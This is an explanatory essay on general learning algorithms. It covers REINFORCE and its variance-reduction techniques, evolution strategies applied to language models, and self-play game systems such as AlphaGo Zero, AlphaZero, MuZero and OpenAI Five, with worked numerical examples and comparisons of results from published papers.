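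A short program generates the digits of π, so Solomonoff induction would come to predict them with near certainty, but Lempel-Ziv compression finds no useful repetition in them and treats them as random. A network that prefers repetitive strings may not prefer strings like these, and the experiments with short formulas and repeated bits do not test whether it does. These experiments are evidence of a fairly general inductive bias, but not of a preference for short programs of every kind.

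Current architectures also have trouble running some short programs. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer uses a bounded amount of computation for each output, and that transformers fail on some simple problems with recursive structure. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit, and Ebtekar and colleagues cite work showing that it moves models towards universal computation. But a machine that can run every short program is not necessarily biased towards short programs when it learns, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether neural networks are.

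They also question the argument from real data. Even if simple patterns have been common so far, expecting them in the next problem takes a further assumption, and the counting argument that ruled out learning from past problems applies here too. The same difficulty affects attempts to train the universal bias into a network. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network to imitate Solomonoff induction using only data generated by random programs with a time limit. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even perfect training data don't determine how the network behaves on new inputs. When such a network succeeds on new inputs, its success is partly due to its architecture and training procedure, which people designed.

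## REINFORCE and evolution strategies

Unlike AIXI, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and evolution strategies, which date back to the 1960s, do not model their environment. Each tries something, receives a score and adjusts its parameters using a one-line formula. The updates are correct on average but very noisy, which makes them the closest practical match to the idea of a simple, unbiased learner that needs only computation.

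### How REINFORCE works

Let τ stand for an episode, one complete run of situations s and actions a, and let R(τ) be its total reward. A policy with parameters θ produces the episode with probability P(τ; θ), so its expected return is

J(θ) = Σ over τ of P(τ; θ) R(τ)

No program can go through every possible episode, and differentiating the sum directly seems to require knowing how the environment behaves. The log-derivative trick gets around both problems. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so ∇P = P ∇log P, and therefore

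∇J(θ) = Σ over τ of P(τ; θ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ)

This sum weights each episode by its probability, so it is an average. A program can estimate it by playing a sample of episodes and taking the mean of R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ).

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(τ; θ) = log p(s₁) + Σ over t of [log π(aₜ | sₜ) + log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

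Here π is the policy and p describes the environment. Only π contains θ, so the environment's terms vanish when one differentiates. What remains is the REINFORCE estimate for one episode:

estimate = R(τ) × Σ over t of ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The environment still determines which episodes occur and how often, but the program does not need a model of the environment's rules. It only has to record its actions, receive a score and differentiate its own network. The score can come from anything that returns a number, such as a game, a set of software tests or a person's rating.

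### A two-action example

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, which earn rewards of 10 and 9. Its policy has one parameter θ and picks the first action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is currently 0.5. The expected reward is 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the true gradient is 0.25.

For this policy, ∇log π is 1 − p = 0.5 for the first action and −p = −0.5 for the second. REINFORCE multiplies these by the rewards, giving an estimate of 5 or −4.5. The mean is correct, but half the estimates have the wrong sign and all of them are far too large in magnitude.

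A baseline is a number that the program subtracts from every reward before multiplying. It does not change the average, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. Their gradients therefore add up to zero, and so does the average of b ∇log π for any fixed b. The variance can change a great deal:

| Baseline | Estimate after action 1 | Estimate after action 2 | Mean | Variance |
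|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −4.5 | 0.25 | 22.56 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Reducing the standard error to 10% of the gradient takes about 36,100 samples without a baseline, 100 with a baseline of 9, and one with a baseline of 9.5. Adding 1,000 to both rewards would make the choice no harder, but REINFORCE without a baseline would then need about 408 million samples. With random rewards or more than two actions, some variance usually remains even with the best baseline.

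The baseline needs no built-in knowledge of the task, since the average of past rewards works well. Adding it is a small change to the algorithm that can save a very large amount of computation. This partly supports Sutton's remark that the field needs good algorithms as well as scale.

### Other ways to reduce the variance

The most direct remedy is a larger batch, which adds no bias but takes proportionally more experience.

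REINFORCE multiplies each action's gradient by the reward of the whole episode, including any reward that arrived before the action. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so on average they contribute nothing to the estimate and only add noise. Reward-to-go removes this noise by counting only the rewards that follow the action, and the estimate stays unbiased.

Many systems also train a value function V, called a critic. Using the critic's predictions as a baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, even when they are inaccurate, because they depend on the situation and not on the action. But if the program bootstraps, meaning it replaces later rewards with the critic's prediction, the critic's errors bias the estimate.

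For example, suppose the two actions give no immediate reward but lead to situations A and B, whose true values are 10 and 9. The critic estimates B correctly but values A at 8. A program that relies on the critic compares 8 with 9 and gets an average gradient of −0.25, which moves the policy towards the worse action. More samples do not help until the critic improves.

Generalized advantage estimation, which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced, allows any compromise between the critic and the actual rewards. It starts from the critic's one-step error,

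δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward for the action at step t and γ is the discount. If δₜ is positive, things went better than the critic predicted. The method then adds up the errors from step t onwards with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The program multiplies ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) by Aₜ instead of the reward. With λ = 0, only the first error counts, and the critic estimates all rewards after the next situation. With λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus a baseline. In the example, without discounting, Aₜ is (1 − λ) times the critic's value for A or B, plus λ times the actual reward, minus a baseline. If the actual rewards vary around 10 and 9 with a standard deviation of 5, the results are as follows.

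| λ | Average estimate (true gradient 0.25) | Variance from the random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.225 | 5.64 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 6.25 |

Here a λ of 0.95 removes a tenth of the gradient and about a tenth of the variance. The reduction in variance is larger in long episodes, where the weights on distant errors shrink towards zero. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, normally uses this technique, so practitioners deliberately accept some estimator bias in a good deal of successful RL.

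### Long sequences

The estimate for an episode of T steps is a sum of T terms, and a language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens. In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (2026), the AI researcher Eric Jang corrected his earlier claim that treating each token as a separate action raises the variance compared with treating the whole answer as one action. If the only reward is a single score at the end, the two estimates are identical. If individual tokens earn rewards, treating them separately lowers the variance because it permits reward-to-go. Developers still tend to score whole answers, since nobody has a reliable way to score single tokens, and properties such as whether a program passes its tests can be checked only once the answer is complete.

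The quadratic growth in variance that Jang describes as the worst case depends only on length. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. T terms form T(T − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If most pairs vary together, their covariances dominate and the variance grows roughly with the square of T.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the variance of the gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of tokens, T, not quadratically as in that worst case. Whatever tokens came before, ∇log π averages zero over the next token, so the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated. The expected squared length of their sum therefore grows in proportion to T, and multiplying by a reward of 0 or 1 cannot increase it. The variance does grow quadratically when the reward also accumulates with length. If each token earns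 +1 or −1 at random, the total reward has variance T, the expected squared length of the summed gradient is proportional to T, and the variance of the estimate grows as T². For 1,000 tokens, reward-to-go cuts this variance from 1,000,000 to 500,500 times the expected squared length of one token's gradient.

### What REINFORCE still needs

An unbiased gradient estimate is of little use if the agent never finds a reward. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for making 20 yes-or-no choices correctly in a row, and 0 otherwise. A random policy succeeds about once in a million episodes, and every estimate is zero until it does. The estimator is still unbiased because a rare large estimate balances the zeros, but an agent trained for 100,000 episodes has a 91% chance of learning nothing.

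Gradient steps must also be able to improve the network. If the policy in the two-action example initially chose the better action with probability 0.001, the true gradient would be about 250 times smaller than at 0.5, and learning would be slow even with perfect estimates. A large network can settle on a policy that no small change improves. People influence both problems through their choice of architecture, starting weights and step size, which REINFORCE does not specify.

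The derivation also assumes episodes, so that the program can match rewards to actions. Abram Demski argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that this assumption is larger than it looks. RL researchers call methods such as REINFORCE model-free, but they usually run them in a simulator, which Demski calls "100% cheating" because the simulator is itself a good model of the environment. Dividing experience into unrelated episodes is a further assumption that an animal cannot make about its own life.

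Demski looks for a method that needs neither. One candidate tries every policy for longer and longer periods, which works only in an ergodic environment, one that keeps returning to the same states. In another, by Jürgen Schmidhuber, the policy decides when to evaluate itself, and the system undoes recent changes if its average reward since making them has fallen below its lifetime average. Demski points out that subtracting the elapsed time from the reward would defeat this system, since every period would look worse than the past. AIXI would avoid this problem because it would model the decline.

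The essay traces the problem to the fact that an agent never sees what reward another action would have brought, the same difference between predicting and acting that limits AIXI. Demski calls this the "gradient gap" and conjectures that learning to act always requires learning to predict first, as a critic does.

In the discussion under the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that REINFORCE works without a critic, and that adding one only makes it more efficient. Demski replied that REINFORCE depends on episodes, and that crediting every action in an episode with all of the episode's rewards amounts to a very simple, hardwired model. Shah then suggested a version without episodes, in which each reward reinforces all earlier actions, but reinforces older ones less.

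Demski at first regarded this decay as a poor model of which actions cause which rewards, but then partly conceded the point. An action that gets undeserved blame one time will get undeserved credit another time, so the errors should cancel in the long run. The decay then represents only how much the agent cares about distant rewards, not which actions cause them. Demski accepted REINFORCE as a "plausible counterexample", while suspecting that it still needs ergodicity. He kept this reservation in a section on policy gradients that he later added to the essay, because the errors cancel only if the agent meets the same situation repeatedly, which in the real world could take longer than the universe will last.

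The concession seems right, since nothing in the derivation restricts the environment or requires the agent to predict it. But if credit decays by 1% per step, an action gets 37% of the credit for a reward 100 steps later and 0.004% for one 1,000 steps later, so the agent hardly learns from distant consequences. Demski's reservation also stands, because the derivation averages over many episodes and a single life provides only one. In practice, a neural network can learn from situations that are similar rather than identical, but which ones it treats as similar depends on its inductive bias.

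### Evolution strategies

Demski counts natural selection as an exception to his conjecture because it compares the actual success of many genomes. An animal cannot learn this way within its lifetime, but a computer can, by running many copies of a policy.

Evolution strategies (ES) do this with random changes to the parameters. The program adds noise to all d parameters, giving θ + σε, where ε contains d independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the change. It runs each changed copy, records the reward R and averages over N copies:

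estimate = (1/Nσ) × Σ over i of R(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

The parameters move towards changes that scored well and away from ones that scored badly. The formula follows from the log-derivative trick. The logarithm of the normal density at x = θ + σε is −|x − θ|²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes ES as REINFORCE for an agent whose single action is to choose an entire set of parameters. A baseline therefore helps here too.

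The estimate is unbiased, but only for a smoothed objective, the average reward of the changed copies:

J_σ(θ) = average of R(θ + σε) over ε

For example, suppose the only parameter is θ, and the reward is 1 if θ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. At θ = −0.1 the true gradient is zero, because a tiny change in θ does not change the reward. With σ = 0.1, about 16% of the copies earn the reward, and the smoothed objective has a gradient of 2.4 in the right direction. Smoothing can also be misleading, since a high peak much narrower than σ almost disappears from the average. Adding more copies does not remove this discrepancy. A smaller σ reduces it but makes the gradient estimate more sensitive to random variation in the scores.

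The variance depends on the number of parameters. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, analyse a case where the reward is locally a straight slope with gradient g and the program tests each change in both directions, which cancels any constant in the reward. The expected squared error for N changes is then

(d + 1)/N × |g|²

Each random change to a network's d parameters lies only slightly along the gradient and mostly along the d − 1 irrelevant directions. For a network with a million parameters, estimating the gradient to within 10% would take about 100 million changes. REINFORCE adds randomness at every action and so tends to do worse in long episodes, whereas evolution strategies add it once per episode but to every parameter.

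Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2017 that ES could nevertheless compete with RL on standard tests. On 1,440 processor cores, ES trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, while the RL algorithm A3C took about 10 hours on 32 cores. ES used 240 core-hours and A3C about 320, so most of the speedup came from spreading a similar amount of computation over more machines. ES is well suited to this because each machine can regenerate the others' random changes from shared seeds, so the machines exchange only scores.

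In simulated walking tasks, ES needed up to ten times as much experience as another RL method, TRPO. OpenAI also found that ES could be 1,000 times slower than backpropagation, the standard way of computing exact gradients, at learning to recognize handwritten digits. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, networks with random parameters hardly ever reached the first key, though random actions occasionally did. Averaging cannot make up for this failure to find rewards, in either ES or REINFORCE.

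### Evolution strategies on language models

By Kaya and Hashemi's formula, a model with seven billion parameters would need about seven billion changes per update just to make the error as small as the gradient. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used a population of 30. Earlier systems used far larger populations for much smaller networks, although accounts of the 2017 work differ. Qiu and colleagues give its population as 10,000, while a later paper gives a maximum of 1,440.

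Qiu and colleagues tested seven models on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number using arithmetic, such as making 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared ES with PPO and with GRPO, an RL method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that four of the models solved. For GRPO, it shows the better of two settings.

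| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, ES gained 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO, with the same number of training evaluations. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every ES run but tuned the RL settings for each model. In a second task, which rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes produced nonsense symbols unless the penalty for drifting from the original model was large enough. ES did not do so even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps because a trick that works only at one exact setting of the parameters has a low reward when averaged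 over nearby settings, but they had no direct evidence. If they are right, the bias of ES is useful here.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) explains why 30 copies suffice, which had been unclear. It examines the training of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. For much of the training, all 30 changed copies performed worse than the current model, yet the current model kept improving. Some changes did less harm than others, so the copies' relative scores still showed which way to move. Moving towards the weighted average of all 30 copies also worked better than moving towards the single best one.

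Their analysis divides each update into a useful step of length α along the gradient and a random step of length α√((d − 1)/N) in irrelevant directions. With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the random step is about 15,000 times longer. It does little damage because the model's reward hardly changes in most directions. Roughly,

expected gain per update = αS − α²C/(2N)

where S measures the strength of the signal and C the total downward curvature of the reward over all directions. The number of copies affects only the second term. Once that term is small, more copies barely help, and in the Sudoku experiment the gain levelled off at around 30.

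Most of the noise remains in the parameters, contrary to the usual argument that it averages away. If the useful steps keep a constant direction over 500 updates, they add up while the random ones partly cancel, but that only reduces the ratio of random to useful movement from about 15,000 to about 700. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found that the total movement of the parameters matched a random walk to within a few per cent. The method works because the network tolerates the noise, and that tolerance comes from the network and its training, not from the update rule. However, Dailey and colleagues found the same paradox in a small image network that started from random weights, so it does not depend on pretraining.

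Random movement on this scale could damage abilities that the reward does not test. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argued in its title that this happens. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argued that other abilities largely survive under suitable settings, and that overfitting to the training set better explains the earlier losses. It also found that ES-trained models were more likely than GRPO-trained ones to solve a problem at least once in several attempts.

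In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) instead made very large populations practical. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the random change to each table of weights from two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers per copy of the model, while ordinary ES needs almost 17 million. EGGROLL made training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster.

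The shortcut introduces another bias. Kaya and Hashemi prove that the average EGGROLL update need not be the gradient of any objective, and construct a case in which it moves the weights away from the best solution. The bias disappears when the reward is a quadratic function of the weights. In two small blocks of a Qwen model, the average update stayed closely aligned with the true gradient. For a table of the size above, the shortcut raises the variance by only 0.098%.

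Sarkar and colleagues also tested whether computation could replace data. They trained a small language model from scratch on batches of only 16 sequences, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. Larger populations did better, and the largest reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. The run with the largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. The two networks differed, and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually choose more elaborate versions. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can learn more from a fixed batch of text when more computation is used. It also suggests that the small populations that suffice for fine-tuning are too small for learning a language from scratch.

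Once a model is pretrained, making more updates may help more than making each update more precise. Kaya and Hashemi replaced EGGROLL's paired tests with a baseline taken from the rest of the population, so each random change needs one test instead of two. With the same number of tests, this halved the squared error of the update but made little difference to accuracy. With the same running time, a 14-billion-parameter model received about 523 updates instead of EGGROLL's 200, and its score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 44.7% to 52.8%.

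ES is a very general training method. Much the same update rule has trained walking figures, Atari players, puzzle solvers and a language model that uses only integers. The systems it produces are usually much narrower. Most of those trained from scratch perform one task, and the more versatile language models get their breadth from pretraining. Even within mathematics, the gains can be uneven. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model with ES, its scores on the 2025 problems from two American school competitions rose from 7% to 33% on AIME but only from 11% to 13% on HMMT.

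## Game-playing systems trained by self-play

A program that plays a game against itself can generate as much experience as computing time allows, which suits methods that need a lot of data, such as policy gradients. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI used self-play to beat the best human players at two very difficult games, Go and the video game Dota 2 respectively. Both companies relied on fairly general methods and a great deal of computation. Their systems are some of the best historical evidence for the claim about simple algorithms, at least in a closed world that a computer can simulate exactly.

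### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with 35 in chess. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2020) that experts had expected this to take at least another ten years.

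AlphaGo started from human knowledge. One neural network learned to predict the moves of strong players from records of their games, then improved through self-play. A second network learned to predict the winner. A tree search combined the two with rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. The networks also received hand-designed, Go-specific features of the position.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games, the hand-designed features and the rollouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the system began with random moves and used a single network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

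| Version | Human games and features | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, a first version of AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. The larger version in the table trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and kept the features and rollouts.

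That match compared two finished programs, so it does not isolate the effect of the human data. Silver and colleagues tested this effect more directly by training the same kind of network to imitate human experts. The imitating network played better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours, despite always being worse at predicting professionals' moves. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up almost immediately.

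### How the training loop works

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and returns a probability P for each move and a value v, its prediction of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, always choosing the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

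Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, N is the number of times those simulations tried the move, and c is a constant. The total includes visits to all the moves available at that point. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and that value is included in the average for every move that led there.

For example, suppose c is 1 and there have been 100 visits. Move A has P = 0.6, N = 80 and Q = 0.50, which gives a score of 0.57. Move B has P = 0.1, N = 5 and Q = 0.55, which gives 0.72. The next simulation therefore tries B, although the network assigned A six times the probability. If B continues to do well, it might end up with 900 of the 1,600 visits, or 56%.

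These shares, written π, become the network's training target for that position. Once the game has ended with result z, gradient descent reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log P + k|θ|²

The first term trains the network to predict the winner, the second trains it to match the search, and the third, scaled by a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing large. In the example, training would raise the network's probability for B from 10% towards 56%. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which provides better targets.

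REINFORCE would instead multiply the gradient for every move in a game by the same final result, so it would credit a blunder if the player went on to win. In AlphaGo Zero, each move has its own target, which greatly reduces the noise. These targets add some estimator bias, because the search relies on the network's own values, which may be wrong. But the network learns its values from the results of finished games, without bootstrapping, so further training can correct them.

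The search also cancels some of the network's errors by averaging its evaluations of many positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the AlphaZero paper, contrasts this with the alpha-beta search of traditional chess programs, which carries the best value it finds back up the tree. Suppose a hundred positions are all worth 0, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the hundred estimates will be about 0.25 on average, while their mean will typically be off by only 0.01. Averaging does not remove errors that the positions share.

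Search greatly increases playing strength. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network is rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points lower than with search and slightly below AlphaGo Fan.

Self-play also solves the problem of finding a reward. A beginner who faced a champion would lose every game and learn very little. Even a player that moves at random wins about half its games against a copy of itself, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. REINFORCE did not get such frequent rewards in the example of 20 correct choices in a row.

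DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the program's success mainly to its new algorithm rather than to computation. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* quotes Silver as saying that "algorithms matter much more" than people assume. Experiments by Silver and colleagues support this. When they trained different networks on the same self-play games, a newer type of layer from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks added about another 600.

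However, the four processors the magazine mentions are the ones AlphaGo Zero needed to play a match. Training took far more computation, which the better algorithm made worthwhile. At 0.4 seconds per move and roughly 150 moves per game, 4.9 million games would take a single machine about nine years, so finishing them in three days requires about a thousand machines.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

Rotating or reflecting a Go board produces an equivalent position. AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not do this because it does not work in chess or shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three games, except that the amount of random exploration was adjusted to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

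Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. AlphaZero then played a 100-game match against a leading program for each game.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won–drawn–lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60–0–40 |

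AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It examined 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million, but chose them much more selectively. Stockfish's evaluation, like Deep Blue's, relied on hand-designed features such as pawn structure and king safety. Twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a program that learned chess from self-play could beat one that used such features. This fits Nielsen's guess that the hand-designed approach would have won in 1997.

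*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt et al., 2019) cites AlphaZero as a clear example of the benefits of generality, since it became stronger at Go after losing its Go-specific parts. But removing those parts may not have caused the gain. AlphaZero played more than four times as many training games as the version of AlphaGo Zero it faced, and the extra games could have made up for no longer using the board's symmetries.

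Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, did not need the game's rules for its search. Instead, it learned three functions. The first turns the current position into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a proposed move, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third takes an internal state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. The tree search runs entirely on these internal states. During training, MuZero compared its predictions with what happened over the next few moves of real games. The internal states only had to produce accurate predictions of rewards, values and moves, so they did not need to resemble a board.

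MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, learning from the pixels on the screen. It still received a list of legal moves in the actual position, and the game software applied the rules and reported the winner. It trained on 20 billion frames per Atari game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play, but scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where evolution strategies had also failed to reach the first reward.

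### Marcus's objection

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which treats cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaGo Zero's designers built in the rules, the board layout, tree search and convolution. They also knew from experience that tree search suits Go, and they left the use of board symmetry out of the chess program because they knew it would hurt performance.

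Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 system for Atari games, which had no built-in rules, no tree search and nothing game-specific beyond the screen, the score and the joystick. If that system could not have mastered Go, as he assumes, AlphaGo Zero's superiority must come partly from its additional structure. Contrary to DeepMind, he concludes that the results demonstrate "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

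Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "unbiased". DeepMind's claim was about domain knowledge, and the AlphaZero paper lists the knowledge the system still used, including the rules, a grid-shaped input and a typical game length used to cut off endless games. Marcus is concerned with inductive bias in general. He is right that the systems had a strong one, as every successful learner must. But whether this bias counts against simple algorithms depends on how many tasks the same structure can serve.

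Later results went against some of his expectations. He thought tree search was of little value in Atari games, and that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero played both kinds of game using tree search and convolution, and was given less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero. Convolution also proved useful in chess, although Silver and colleagues point out that it suits Go better, because a local pattern means much the same anywhere on a Go board, while in chess a queen can cross the whole board and pawns move in only one direction. When they replaced the grid-shaped encoding of chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost the same.

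Hessel and colleagues tested more directly whether removing built-in structure makes a learner more general. They took choices that Atari researchers usually make by hand, such as limiting the size of rewards, fixing the discount rate, repeating each action a set number of times and simplifying the image, and replaced them with components that adapt during learning. Performance on the 57 Atari games remained competitive. On 28 simulated control tasks, without any further tuning, the adaptive system did much better than a comparable one using the choices that had helped on Atari.

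Marcus's narrower conclusion has held up better. He argued that AlphaZero's success is evidence for its mechanisms only in games like Go, which are two-player games with fixed rules, no chance and no hidden information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Dota 2 differs from Go in several of these ways, so it is a broader test.

### Proximal policy optimization

OpenAI trained its Dota program with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced in 2017. PPO limits how far each batch of experience can change the policy, because a plain policy gradient is correct only for the policy that collected the data. After one large step, or several small ones on the same batch, the old estimates may no longer be useful for improving the changed policy.

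For each action in the batch, PPO calculates the ratio

ρ = new probability of the action / probability when the agent took it

It also estimates the action's advantage A, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic had predicted. PPO then maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the given range to the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, suppose the agent took an action that had a probability of 0.10. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, there is nothing further to gain once it has fallen to 0.08. A change in the wrong direction still counts in full, so the program can undo it.

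Clipping makes the update a biased estimate of the policy gradient, but it also makes a few lucky or unlucky games less likely to ruin a policy that took weeks to learn. It requires only slightly more code than a basic policy gradient method.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. Each player controls a hero with special abilities, sees only part of the map and collects gold to buy equipment. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game. Its network had 159 million parameters, and a separate copy controlled each hero. It started from random weights and used neither human games nor tree search. In 80% of its training games, it played against its latest version, and in the rest it played against older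 ones so that it would not lose the ability to beat them.

The main run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and included about 180 days of actual training. It used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 7 × 10²² operations. OpenAI (2019) reported that the program played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota.

A single game gives a very noisy estimate of the policy gradient, because thousands of decisions by ten heroes contribute to each outcome. OpenAI reduced this noise by averaging over large batches. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs each processed 120 short sequences of 16 time steps, or 2,949,120 time steps per update. Successive moments of a game are similar, so averaging over them removes less noise than averaging over the same number of independent time steps would.

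Batches eight times larger, at 983,000 instead of 123,000 time steps, made early training about 2.5 times faster. This saved months but required about three times as much computation in total. A simple model explains why the returns diminish. Let g be the true gradient and V the variance of the estimate from one sample. With N independent samples, equal curvature in all directions and the best step size, the progress per update is proportional to

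1 / (1 + V/(N|g|²))

Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress while noise dominates, but hardly helps once the noise is small compared with the gradient. A 2.5-fold speedup from an eightfold increase implies that V/(N|g|²) was about 2.2 for the smaller batch. Another eightfold increase would then speed up training by only about 23%. These estimates are rough because Berner and colleagues did not adjust the step size for each batch size. They also suspected that large batches become more useful later in training, when improvements are harder to find.

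The computation provided fresh experience as well as averaging. Using each sample two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent. Data only a few minutes out of date also slowed training considerably.

### Long horizons and shaped rewards

Many researchers had believed that games as long as Dota 2 would require new algorithms, such as hierarchical RL, in which a high-level policy sets goals for a lower-level one. OpenAI Five handled the length by discounting future rewards very slowly. Berner and colleagues define its time horizon as the length of a time step, 0.133 seconds, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. They took a skilled version with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with longer horizons. It won more games as the horizon increased, up to the longest horizons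 they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes.

OpenAI Five's long-term learning depended on biased estimates. OpenAI used generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, which gives a reward ten seconds after an action only about 2% of its full weight in the estimate. Later rewards affect the estimate almost entirely through the critic's predictions. OpenAI Five is therefore evidence that a general method can work at scale, but not that its estimates must be unbiased.

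People also built a good deal of their knowledge of Dota into the program. It received about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game, such as the health and position of each unit, rather than the screen image. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy and controlled the courier that delivers them. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II around the same time, based similar choices on statistics from human games.

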